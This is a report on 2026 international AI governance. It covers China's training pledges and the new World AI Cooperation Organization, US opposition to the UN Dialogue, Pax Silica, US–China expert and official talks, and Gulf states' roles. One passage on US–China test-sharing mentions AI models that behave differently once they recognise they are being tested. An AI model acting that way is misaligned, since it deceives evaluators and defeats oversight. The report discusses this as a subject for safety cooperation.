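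The same article mentions that Chinese scientists on the UN's scientific panel spoke in Geneva and publicised China's AI achievements, its experience governing AI and its contributions abroad. That fits badly with the panel's rule that members serve as individuals. But the ministry may have claimed credit for remarks the scientists made on their own behalf.

Jia Guide, China's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, spoke in the session on AI divides. He called the UN the main channel and wanted it to focus on capacity-building. He defined digital sovereignty as each country's right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”* (2026).

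### Who is asking countries to take sides?

Jia almost certainly meant the United States, though he did not name it. On 25 and 26 June, the State Department had held a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. Tanner and colleagues report that ten new partners joined, bringing the total to 24. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a joint statement supporting AI policies that promote growth.

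China had already complained of coercion after the United States accused it in April over the intellectual property of AI laboratories. A Chinese spokesperson called the accusation "utterly groundless" and told the United States to stop its "technological coercion", according to CGTN's *China urges US to stop technological coercion, says spokesperson* (2026). The United States also restricts sales of advanced chips to China.

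Countries can still deal with both sides. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the agreement for China's new AI organisation three weeks later. The Pax Silica declaration is not binding, so pressure to choose a side is more likely to come with particular purchases. For example, a government that wants the best American chips may have to keep Chinese equipment out of the same data centre.

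Jia described a right that belongs to governments, not to the people who use AI. China blocks many foreign chatbots, which could also count as digital sovereignty under his definition.

### How many people would China train?

China Daily, a state newspaper, reported that Li Lecheng offered 200 training programmes for Global South countries over five years. The ministry's account of his speech omits this figure. The offer was not new, as Premier Li Qiang had announced 200 programmes on AI and the digital economy at the BRICS summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, Emirates7 reported. China's aid agency repeated the promise that December (Zhou, 2025, *China pioneers Digital South project in interests of tech equality*).

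Each time, the programmes were due over "the next five years", so China has until mid-2030 if the period runs from the first announcement, or mid-2031 if it runs from Geneva.

When President Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, he promised developing countries 5,000 "opportunities" in AI training and seminars over five years (Xi 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*). The Chinese text uses the word for places on a course, so the promise covers at most 5,000 people, and fewer if some attend twice.

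China has not explained whether those 5,000 places are part of the 200 programmes. The size of its usual courses suggests that they could be:

| Basis for the estimate | People per course | People in 200 courses |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all Chinese training for developing countries over five years | About 20 | About 4,000 |
| An AI course in Shanghai in April 2026 | 21 | 4,200 |
| A seminar on economic planning in August 2026 | 25 (planned) | 5,000 |

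The average is based on Foreign Minister Wang Yi's statement in April, reported by China Daily, that China had trained more than 200,000 people in over 10,000 programmes. The planned size of the August seminar comes from its information sheet, *全球发展倡议下区域经济规划、发展和实践研修班项目简介表*.

The two promises can't match exactly, because Xi's places are all for AI, while the 200 programmes also cover the digital economy. But adding them together could count many people twice.

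Even if all 5,000 places are new, dividing them equally among the more than 130 members of the Group of 77 would give each country about 38, or fewer than eight a year. That could make a real difference to a small regulator with three people who understand AI, but it would do little for a country that needs thousands of engineers. China should have no trouble providing the places, since 5,000 is only 2.5% of the number of people Wang said it had trained in the previous five years.

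The April course gives some idea of what participants would get. It brought 21 people from 12 countries, including Pakistan, Indonesia and Ethiopia, to Shanghai for two weeks. China's science ministry hosted it, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *CGAIG Supported the Successful Hosting of the International Training Program* (2026). Two weeks is enough to teach an official what to ask a supplier, but not to train someone to build or test a model. In Geneva, the Group of 77 and China had asked for permanent support for universities and regulators instead of isolated courses.

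China would probably pay for most of the training, although neither promise came with a budget. A Chinese scholarship fund and the government of Zhejiang province covered the full cost of a 2023 course for Southeast Asian officials, business people and academics, according to *Introduction for China-ASEAN Digital Economy Seminar* (2023).

### What earlier programmes delivered

That 2023 course was part of China's promise in November 2022 to train 1,000 people from ASEAN countries in digital skills within three years. The organisers planned to bring about 200 people a year to Zhejiang, and expected about 60 on the first course. At 200 a year, Zhejiang would have trained about 600 people in three years, so China needed other courses to reach 1,000.

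In July 2024, China and 26 African countries agreed on a similar plan to train at least 1,000 digital professionals and carry out ten demonstration projects by mid-2027 (Ma, 2024, *China and 26 African countries launch action plan to boost digital cooperation*). A scheme called C Star had involved more than 1,500 young entrepreneurs from 27 African countries by the end of 2025, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance. But it covers 15 sectors, including e-commerce, so that figure is a poor measure of AI training.

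The closest precedent is China's AI capacity-building plan of September 2024. Geopolitechs reported that the plan promised ten AI training and seminar projects by the end of 2025. A year into the plan, China's Foreign Ministry said China had organised "multiple" programmes but gave no number. According to China Daily, by May 2026 a UN group of countries led by China and Zambia had held four open meetings and three workshops in China over two years, attended by nearly 200 representatives.

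These figures show that China does run courses, but they are mostly counts of people and events. Nobody seems to have published how many participants later used what they learnt, or whether their governments test AI systems better. In Geneva, Egypt proposed judging training by its results, which would be a useful check on the 5,000 places.

### What Xi promised in Shanghai

The Shanghai conference, held from 17 to 20 July, drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations and more than 1,500 experts, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Xi attended in person for the first time (Asia Times, 2026). António Guterres also spoke, as did the president of Kazakhstan and the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand.

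Besides the training places, Xi promised AI cooperation centres with six groups of countries: ASEAN, the Arab League, the African Union, the Latin American and Caribbean bloc CELAC, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization and BRICS. China had already launched an AI centre with BRICS in 2024. Xi did not say where the others would be or what equipment they would have.

He also promised to help 30 countries use MAZU, a Chinese AI system that warns of dangerous weather. This may be the most useful of his promises, because a warning can save lives even where few people own a computer. But countries with few weather stations would also need ground measurements to check its forecasts.

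None of the promises included chips or time on Chinese supercomputers, which many poorer countries want most. *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026) reports that delegates in Shanghai warned of advanced computing becoming concentrated in rich economies. China may have little computing power to spare. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) describes limited access to leading chips as a constraint on Chinese developers. One response is Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which can link up to 8,192 of the company's own AI chips to work as one large computer.

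On safety, Xi also called for technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses to keep AI under human control, and opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. The conference chair's statement, already out on the first day, went further and asked leading AI companies to develop new models prudently and equip them with guardrails. It also supported the UN's Dialogue and scientific panel (Jiemian, *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*, 2026). As a chair's statement, it is weak evidence that all the delegations agreed.

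### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the previous Shanghai conference, in July 2025. Xi promoted the idea at that year's summit of Asia-Pacific economies, where the United States skipped the leaders' meeting. On 16 July 2026, ten days after the Dialogue opened, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where WAICO will have its headquarters. Guterres attended the ceremony, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026).

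The signatories included ten African and twelve Asian countries, as well as Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Eight more signed at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). By November, China was counting 38 founding members. The total fits if China was not one of the original 29:

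29 + 8 + China = 38

No Western country has joined, and India's World does not expect any to. The organisation is formally open to every country.

WAICO's tasks include capacity-building, technical standards, interoperability and open-source AI. A Council of member states will make decisions and can admit observers, and a Secretariat will carry out the decisions, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. SESEC, which follows Chinese standards for European organisations, compares WAICO to the Global Partnership on AI, an older group linked to the OECD, but says WAICO focuses on developing countries.

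The organisation is not yet fully operating. In November, China became the first founding member to ratify the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Members will gain little from joining until the organisation has staff, money and a first project.

### Is it a rival to the UN?

A journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry nearly this question on 17 July. Spokesperson Lin Jian replied that China was committed to advancing AI governance under the UN framework and supported the Global Digital Compact (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026*). He did not explain which tasks would belong to the UN and which to WAICO. In 2025, the ministry had said it expected WAICO and the Dialogue to reinforce each other.

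The Dialogue has no budget and cannot run courses or write a technical standard, so WAICO would fill a gap if it did those things. But WAICO is independent of the UN, and its founding agreement commits it only to follow the purposes of the UN Charter. Tanner and colleagues see it as part of China's ambition to build an alternative set of institutions.

A conflict would be most likely over standards. The 38 members are about a fifth of the UN's membership. If they agreed in Shanghai on a method of testing AI and then defended it together in New York, other countries would have less chance to shape it. But the G7 did much the same when it wrote its own code for AI developers before the Dialogue existed. In September, China still called the UN the main channel while setting up separate talks with the United States.

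### Who welcomes the offer?

Several experts from developing countries praised China's approach in a China Daily article, *Experts praise Beijing's role in bridging global AI divide* (Yang, 2026). Carlos Correa, who runs the South Centre, called the creation of WAICO very encouraging. Hernan Borisonik, an Argentine researcher, especially valued China's emphasis on capacity-building, because governing AI takes scientific institutions and education as well as laws. China Daily is a state newspaper and had reason to choose sympathetic experts, but the South Centre had made similar demands for technology and finance at the Dialogue.

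The best example in the article is a language model for Lao, the official language of Laos, which Chinese companies helped to build in 2025. Alex Gakuru, who directs a Kenyan centre for technology law, said the Lao government's role in it showed that countries could work with China and keep control of their language and culture. Few commercial developers would build a model for a language with so few speakers. Whether the model makes Laos more independent depends on who can update it. Lao engineers can improve it if they have the model and its training data, but otherwise they will need the Chinese companies for every new version.

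In *China's vision for global AI governance*, Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, defends the offer on different grounds, arguing that uses of AI in health, farming and schools are often more urgent for poorer countries than debates about frontier models. This fairly describes what many governments asked for in Geneva. But a hospital that adopts AI also needs someone to test it, so these uses are hard to separate from those debates.

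### What do the critics say?

One criticism is that China has announced more than it has committed to. In May, before the agreement was signed, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) wrote that the WAICO proposal gave little logistical or administrative detail, but was a sign that China intended to shape AI governance. The agreement has since settled the organisation's structure, but China's announcements still give no budget.

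Another view is that Chinese influence comes mainly from free models. *Two Symphonies, One World*, an essay on the newsletter site Substack, argues that a poor country choosing between a costly American model and a free Chinese one is making an economic decision before a political one. A university in Lusaka can download a Chinese model today, adapt it and run it on its own machines without a place on a course or an agreement signed in Shanghai. This helps more than anything in Xi's speech, but the companies publish their models for commercial reasons and could stop if those reasons changed.

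The essay also warns that "giving away the infrastructure today means owning the ecosystem tomorrow". The risk is real but easy to exaggerate, since China could not switch off a downloaded model in a dispute. Dependence would build up slowly, as engineers learn one company's tools, ministries build services around its models, and officials trained in Shanghai write purchasing rules based on what they saw there. After ten years, changing supplier could be expensive for a country even if nobody had forced it to stay.

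Standards can have a similar effect. During the Geneva summit that followed the Dialogue, a Chinese government research academy invited organisations around the world to pool their methods and resources for testing AI models. Poorer countries need such tests, but whoever designs them influences which failures count. Chinese law requires public chatbots to avoid content the government considers subversive, so a test based on Chinese rules might mark a truthful answer about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings as a failure. The same test could still be good at detecting dangerous medical advice.

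*Beijing offers countries of the Global South an alternative*, by Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service, presents WAICO as a challenge to Western standards. Ukraine has an interest in portraying it that way, since Russia and Belarus are founding members. However, the United States also promotes its own standards. *Two Symphonies, One World* cites a Carnegie analysis by Arindrajit Basu, which found that the Trump administration's AI plan does so through American infrastructure.

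A government that wants help from China or the United States would probably be safest using several suppliers, as Brazil recommended in Geneva. It could send officials to Shanghai, run a Chinese model on American chips and have its own university test the result, though the university's work is the one part neither country has promised to pay for.

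## Where do the United States and China discuss AI risk, if not at the UN?

The United States and China discuss AI risk mainly with each other. Experts from the two countries have met since 2019, and the governments resumed official talks in September 2026, more than two years after a first attempt went badly. The clearest limit both have publicly accepted is that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China also takes part in the UN process. The United States objects to that process but sent a speaker to Geneva.

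### What the United States objects to

The United States let the General Assembly create the Dialogue by consensus in August 2025. At the same meeting, it demanded a vote on another text, on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. It could also have demanded a vote on the AI resolution.

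The public objections began a month later, in September 2025. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a UN debate that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", Axios reported in *The world pushes ahead on AI safety*.

On 12 February 2026, the United States demanded a vote on the 40 experts whom António Guterres had nominated to the Panel. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who, it said, helped manage a state-owned bank.

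The American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to regulate technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Many American allies disagreed. Cyprus welcomed the Panel on behalf of the European Union and 15 other countries, including Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea.

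Eight days later, Kratsios told the AI summit in New Delhi that "we totally reject global governance of AI". According to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026), he said the Dialogue was one of the forums that maintain "a general atmosphere of fear". He argued that governments could use central control of AI for tyranny, and that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies from new competitors and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy.

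The White House also worries that Russia and China could shape global AI standards, so it does not want to give transnational organisations authority over them, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). But the article also reports that a State Department official saw some value in working with other countries on harms that AI is already causing.

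### What Strickland told the Dialogue

Katie Strickland's speech on 7 July was milder than Kratsios's. According to the UN transcript, she did not repeat his rejection of global governance or mention the Panel or China. She spoke mostly about adoption, saying that people will benefit from AI only if they use it widely, and that governments can help by using it in their own services and making sure someone is accountable when people misapply it.

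She said that companies know the state and direction of AI development intimately and that government does not. She concluded that, in AI security, only voluntary cooperation between companies and government is "agile enough" to deal with new problems as they appear. She also said the Trump administration was working with Congress on a national framework to protect children, prevent censorship, respect intellectual property and support workers.

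She offered American technology to other countries. She hoped that spreading the "full AI stack", everything from chips to finished applications, would lead to bilateral diplomacy and development. The transcript breaks off as she invites other countries to join the United States, probably because she ran out of time.

The United States did not contradict its policy by speaking in Geneva, because the Dialogue cannot make rules and so cannot govern AI. For the same reason, it is hard to see how the Dialogue could exercise the central control that Kratsios fears.

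### Pax Silica, the American alternative

Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, is the main group the United States offers its partners. At its second summit, on 25 June 2026, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg presented a declaration that urges governments to treat AI mainly as an opportunity.

Helberg also described digital sovereignty as the belief that a country should build and control every layer of its technology. He preferred "innovation sovereignty", the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). China's ambassador, Jia Guide, had used "digital sovereignty" in Geneva to mean the freedom to choose AI products without taking sides. Each idea suits the country that proposed it, because a government that follows Helberg's advice will probably buy American technology, while one that follows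 Jia's can keep buying Chinese technology.

Tanner and colleagues list the ten partners that joined in June, including the European Union, Germany, El Salvador and Costa Rica. El Salvador and Costa Rica also have leading roles in the Dialogue, and neither seems to have seen a conflict between that role and joining.

Pax Silica concentrates on supply chains and does little of what the Dialogue was set up to do. On 1 July, the State Department invited bids for three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each. The money is for a digital system that will help chips, AI equipment and minerals pass through customs faster, starting in Panama's ports. The system could help a country that ships or buys chips, but the funding would not pay for a university's computing time or for testing a medical chatbot in Tigrinya.

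### How good is the American case?

American officials' strongest argument is about speed. In September 2024, member states promised to start a global dialogue, and they first met for it in July 2026. If the length of task that AI agents can complete doubled every 4.6 months, as in the Panel's chart, it grew about 25-fold over that period. By contrast, a company and a government agency can agree within days to test a new model.

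Few countries can build frontier models. If the United States and China agreed on how to test whether models help people make biological weapons, their agreement would cover most of the leading developers. Getting the other 191 UN member states to agree would take much longer and might not improve the tests much.

But these arguments against waiting for the UN are not arguments against letting it hold a meeting or publish a scientific report. A defender of the American position could reply that international bodies tend to gain power over time. The concern is reasonable, because an early draft of the Dialogue's terms provided for a General Assembly resolution on AI governance. Even so, the United States would have a better chance of keeping the UN from gaining power this way if it took a full part in the talks.

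Annalena Baerbock answered the complaint about the UN's mandate at the opening in Geneva by quoting the UN Charter, which commits members to cooperate on international problems of an "economic, social, cultural or humanitarian character". Her answer is convincing, at least as a case for discussing AI at the UN. AI also affects peace and human rights, which the American representative had included among the UN's core missions.

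Kratsios's claim that safety rules isolate developing countries is weaker, because those countries mostly want the UN to do more. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted the American demand for a vote and repeated the group's call for international frameworks that include developing countries fairly.

Events in June also damaged the American offer. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards. Three days later, the US government restricted foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from everyone, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). The government later lifted the restriction on Fable but limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks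 in September* (2026) links the government's pressure to a hacking incident connected with China.

Foreign customers lost a product overnight, less than two weeks before Helberg urged their governments to rely on partners instead of building everything themselves. The American government may have had good security reasons, and the episode shows that it will control a model centrally when it considers the danger serious enough.

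President Trump has become more willing to discuss AI risks, but not to accept global rules. In September he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", a position that *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted with Xi Jinping's. In early November he said he did not mind guardrails if they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). Later that month he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

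### How the experts' talks work

The longest-running of these exchanges is a track II dialogue on AI and security between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In track II dialogues, experts and former officials meet without speaking for their governments, while official talks are called track I. The two institutions began the dialogue in October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026.

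The participants look for policies that both governments might accept. R. David Edelman, a former American official now at MIT, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that the experts can explore an idea in detail and take it home to officials, who may adopt, change or ignore it. Governments have "total deniability", so they risk little if the idea fails. Edelman added that people in government rarely have time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies.

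He had also taken part in a UN group of experts on cybersecurity, which he said worked in a similar way. Its members tried to anticipate policy and reach common understandings, and governments could then disregard the result.

The talks have continued without much trust between the two countries. Edelman said mutual interest keeps them going, since both governments fear that AI could help terrorists or draw the two countries into a war that neither wants. Ryan Hass, a former official who directs the Brookings China centre, said some meetings had seemed to achieve nothing while others had moved the talks forward a lot.

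Hass and Edelman recorded this conversation in Geneva while attending a conference on AI, security and ethics that the UN's disarmament research institute organised on 18 and 19 June. The Dialogue opened more than two weeks later, so their remarks do not assess how it went.

According to CISS (2026), the Chinese delegation attended the UN's exchange on military AI from 15 to 17 June. On 17 June it also met the Brookings team for a session between formal rounds. On 18 and 19 June it joined the UN conference, where Edelman appeared on stage with Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS.

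Most of the seven Chinese delegates were scholars of security or law, and one had taught at China's National Defense University. During the visit, China's disarmament ambassador briefed them on the government's positions. They did not officially represent China, but they were in contact with its government. This makes them useful to the Americans, who want to know what Beijing might accept, but it may also make them cautious about departing from official policy.

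### Definitions and nuclear weapons

The two sides have published research reports and three reports on AI terminology. Without agreed definitions, negotiators can easily misunderstand each other. For example, many American companies say they are trying to build "artificial general intelligence", a system that can learn and reason across many fields. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University points out in a paper for CISS that Chinese strategy documents do not use the term explicitly. Washington and Beijing could therefore interpret an agreement to limit such systems differently, or the agreement could be meaningless.

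The two governments have come closest to a shared rule on nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden both affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use them. By then, the experts had been discussing AI and security for five years. They may have helped, but the timing does not prove it, and any influence is hard to trace because governments can deny having used the experts' ideas.

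The rule also leaves open the difficult question of how much a leader may rely on software when making the decision. Software could sort satellite images, classify some as showing a missile launch and recommend a response. A president who then ordered an attack would have made the decision, but would have relied on software at every earlier step. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a set of five Chinese papers, Qi Haotian of Peking University similarly argues that the two countries must manage whole systems in which people and machines interact at many points, not just the final decision.

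Sun Chenghao of CISS considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. He proposes dividing these systems, and possible conflicts, into steps so that experts can identify the risks at each. The two governments could then agree on red lines. This is more practical than a general promise, but each side would have to discuss how its nuclear forces work. Sun accepts that neither is likely to be very open about that soon.

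### What each side wrote in 2026

The CISS papers, published in June, are not joint statements with Brookings. MacCarthy and Schonander also gave their own view in their July article on the Brookings website. Together, the papers and the article show where experts in the two countries agree.

Both want regular talks about AI that could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Xiao Qian warns that a government could mistake an accident for an attack. If an AI system malfunctions and disrupts another country's power grid, for instance, officials there may have only hours to decide whether it was deliberate. She suggests better communication about serious incidents, joint discussion of safety tests, and confidence-building measures for military AI and cybersecurity.

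MacCarthy and Schonander want the official talks to be narrower. Each government would send technical experts to explain how it tests models and reduces risks, without asking for anything in return. The talks would not cover American export controls on chips, Chinese access to American models, or limits on the open-source models that Chinese companies publish. MacCarthy and Schonander exclude these topics because an argument about any of them could end the talks.

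Their plan has the best chance of getting started, but sharing test methods carries some risk. A detailed test for whether a model can break into a power company could show the other side which attacks to try. The experts could begin with less sensitive subjects, such as how to tell whether a model behaves differently because it has recognised a test.

The Chinese papers are less even-handed about who should change. Xiao asks Washington to stop treating China only as a rival and criticises the use of national security to justify technology controls, but she asks nothing similar of Beijing. Her description of the risks is still close to that of American experts, which matters more for the talks than agreement about who is to blame.

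### The official talks, from Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts under two senior officials, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. MacCarthy and Schonander report that the discussion moved from AI risks to politics and trade. Hass called the meeting "shambolic" and blamed poor preparation, because the two sides had arrived with different ideas about the agenda and what they could achieve. Sun was more positive, calling it a cautious but meaningful step.

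Interest in official talks revived after Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the software flaws it had found. Anthropic gave no Chinese organisation access to the model, and its chief executive refused a request from a Chinese think tank. China therefore had reason to worry about attacks made possible by a model it could not examine, and the United States had reason to expect Chinese developers to build something similar soon.

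Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they would set up a protocol on best practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". China's Foreign Ministry confirmed only that the leaders had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI, which could cover almost anything, not just the specific task Bessent described. The same kind of mismatch had spoiled the 2024 meeting.

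Outside experts also disagreed about the purpose of the talks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wanted agreements that would somewhat limit Chinese AI development and modestly limit American development. The analyst Paul Triolo hoped for a way to manage crises, with red lines on cyberattacks, biological weapons and military escalation. By July, he expected the first meeting to settle only basic terms, such as the definition of a frontier model. The track II experts' reports on terminology could help with that.

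Bessent discussed an AI mechanism with Vice Premier He Lifeng shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September, according to International Business Times' *Bessent Said His Meeting With a Top Chinese Counterpart Was 'Successful.'* (2026). The September talks were the two countries' first AI dialogue under Trump, though *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls them the first between the countries. After the summit, the United States announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

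An incident channel could reduce the danger that Xiao described. If an AI agent on a Chinese server attacked an American hospital, officials in Washington could ask Beijing whether it knew about the attack and could stop it. The channel would work only if someone with authority answered quickly and the other side believed the answer. The two governments would also have to decide which incidents to report, since neither will want to reveal its own secret operations.

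Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said that AI should remain "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that none of the written statements released after the talks mentioned this agreement.

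| Date | What both governments confirmed | What only one side reported |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024, Geneva | They held talks on AI | |
| November 2024 | Humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | |
| May 2026, Beijing | They would start an official dialogue on AI | United States: a protocol to keep powerful models from non-state groups |
| September 2026, Washington | They discussed AI | United States: a continuing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents |
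| November 2026, Shenzhen | They discussed AI and the need to control it | United States: humans must be involved in all military decisions made with AI |

Bessent's last claim would be the most important if China confirmed it, because it would extend the 2024 rule on nuclear weapons to every military use of AI. For now it is an American official's account of a private conversation. It is also vague, because a human could be "involved" by choosing a target or only by switching on the system that chooses it. The United States opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons the same month, so there is little reason to assume Bessent meant that a human must choose the target.

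### Do direct talks weaken the UN process?

The direct talks cannot replace the Dialogue, because they cover only a few of its subjects. The talks between Bessent and He will not make computing power cheaper for Bangladesh, and Kenya has no assurance that anyone will warn it when Washington and Beijing discuss an incident that could also affect Kenyan hospitals. Even on the dangers of frontier models, other countries that import these systems need to know how developers test them.

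Kratsios rejected global governance in September 2025, eight months before Trump and Xi agreed to resume official talks, so the talks did not cause the American opposition to the UN process. If the talks failed, the United States would probably still not take a larger part in the Dialogue. China has taken part in both the talks and the Dialogue, and is also setting up its own organisation in Shanghai.

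Direct talks could still weaken the UN process by settling important questions before other countries can discuss them. Suppose the two governments define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it. Companies and standards bodies would have good reason to adopt that definition, even if it left out smaller models that people in poorer countries use more. Other governments could object in New York, but by then the definition would be hard to change.

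Edelman expects American and Chinese talks to remain at the forefront because the two countries have the most to gain and lose. He was sceptical of an idea popular at the June conference, an international AI agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities. He said international organisations may be even slower than governments, and that private companies build AI, whereas governments have controlled nuclear weapons from the start. He also pointed out that purely intergovernmental bodies usually exclude companies and civil society. The same criticism applies to official talks between two governments, while the Dialogue at least admits companies and civil society.

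The two processes could help each other. Xiao Qian had already presented definitions of key terms at the UN's exchange on military AI in June, although they were China's and had not been agreed with the Americans. Sun proposes that China and the United States ask Britain, France and Russia to accept human control of nuclear weapons, and then take the principle to the UN. Britain and France had made a similar commitment with the United States in 2022, so Russia would be the most important addition.

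Sun insists he does not want a "G2", in which two powers decide for everyone else. He suggests joint projects through the UN on disaster warnings, public health and farming. These would be easier to agree on than military limits and give poorer countries something they have asked for. But they would need American support for UN work on AI, which the Trump administration has shown little sign of giving.

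MacCarthy and Schonander prefer to add other countries gradually, through a network of technical officials that has no power to regulate. The United States may find this easier to accept. The existing network of AI safety institutes could have served this purpose, but it did not include China when it started.

Costa Rica wants regulators to agree on common terms and compatible incident reports before the Dialogue meets again in May 2027, and American and Chinese officials need much the same things for their own talks. The easiest first step would be for the two governments to publish their definitions and a blank incident form, which would reveal nothing about any particular attack. Other countries could then propose changes before the two governments get used to their own version.

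## What part did the Gulf states play?

The Gulf states presented themselves in Geneva as partners of poorer countries. They have money, energy and plans for some of the world's largest data centres, but they announced few new commitments at the Dialogue. Qatar launched an alliance on AI ethics, and Bahrain described early work towards a possible treaty. No Gulf government appears to have announced new funding there for computing power in poorer countries.

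The Gulf Cooperation Council has six members: Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman. All six also belong to the Group of 77, although Qatar and the UAE are richer per person than many European countries.

### What the delegations said and announced

| State | Senior representative | Spoke in the government plenary | New initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Abdullah Alswaha, communications minister | Monday | An ethics guide, with partners |
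| UAE | Omar Sultan Al Olama, minister of state for AI | Monday | None |
| Qatar | Mohammed bin Ali Al Mannai, communications minister | Monday | Global Alliance for AI Ethics |
| Bahrain | Sheikh Abdullah bin Ahmed Al Khalifa, telecommunications minister | Tuesday | Early work on an AI treaty study |
| Oman | Ali bin Amer Al Shidhani, communications undersecretary | No | None |
| Kuwait | Unclear | No | None |

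Alswaha told the plenary that two countries hold 90% of the world's compute. The Panel's report gives the same figure for the largest known AI supercomputers. According to the UN transcript, he wanted the UN to declare AI an "existential necessity" and called Saudi Arabia "your partner of choice". His example weakens the case for a declaration. He said the UN had declared the internet a necessity ten years ago and that countries had then "failed collectively", and 2.2 billion people are still offline.

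Alswaha's delegation included the head of the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) and representatives of the state's Human Rights Commission, according to the communications ministry's notice, *Saudi Arabia to Participate with Ministerial Delegation in Global AI Governance Dialogue* (MCIT, 2026). Alswaha met ministers from Qatar, Pakistan, Costa Rica and Barbados. The ministry's account, *Communications Minister Holds Bilateral Meetings in Geneva to Strengthen Partnerships* (2026), describes talks about possible partnerships and mentions no signed agreement.

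SDAIA also held a session with the Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO), a Riyadh-based body whose members are mostly developing countries, and a Saudi centre for AI ethics. The DCO launched a guidebook on ethical AI there, according to RNA News' *DCO, SDAIA and ICAIRE Convene High-Level Session* (2026).

Saudi Arabia's most useful contribution may have come before the Dialogue. Senegal's minister, speaking for the new network of AI capacity-building centres, told the plenary that Saudi Arabia and Kenya had started the network in 2025. Shanghai's government had stressed a Chinese university's role in coordinating the launch. Both accounts could be true, but Senegal's is better evidence of who had the idea because Senegal was not claiming credit for itself.

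Al Olama spoke mainly about how to keep AI from becoming tyrannical. He said many people must have access to it, its infrastructure must be spread out, and independent institutions such as the UN should shape its future. He added that the UAE was investing in AI infrastructure in Africa and South America, but gave no amounts or specific locations.

Aletihad's *On behalf of UAE President, Omar Sultan Al Olama participates* (2026) republished the Emirati state news agency's account of the speech. In that account, Al Olama said that AI agents would handle half of government operations within two years, and asked countries to shift from regulation to the "governance of impact and outcomes". Neither point is in the UN transcript. The agency may have used a longer written statement, so the transcript is the safer guide to what delegates heard.

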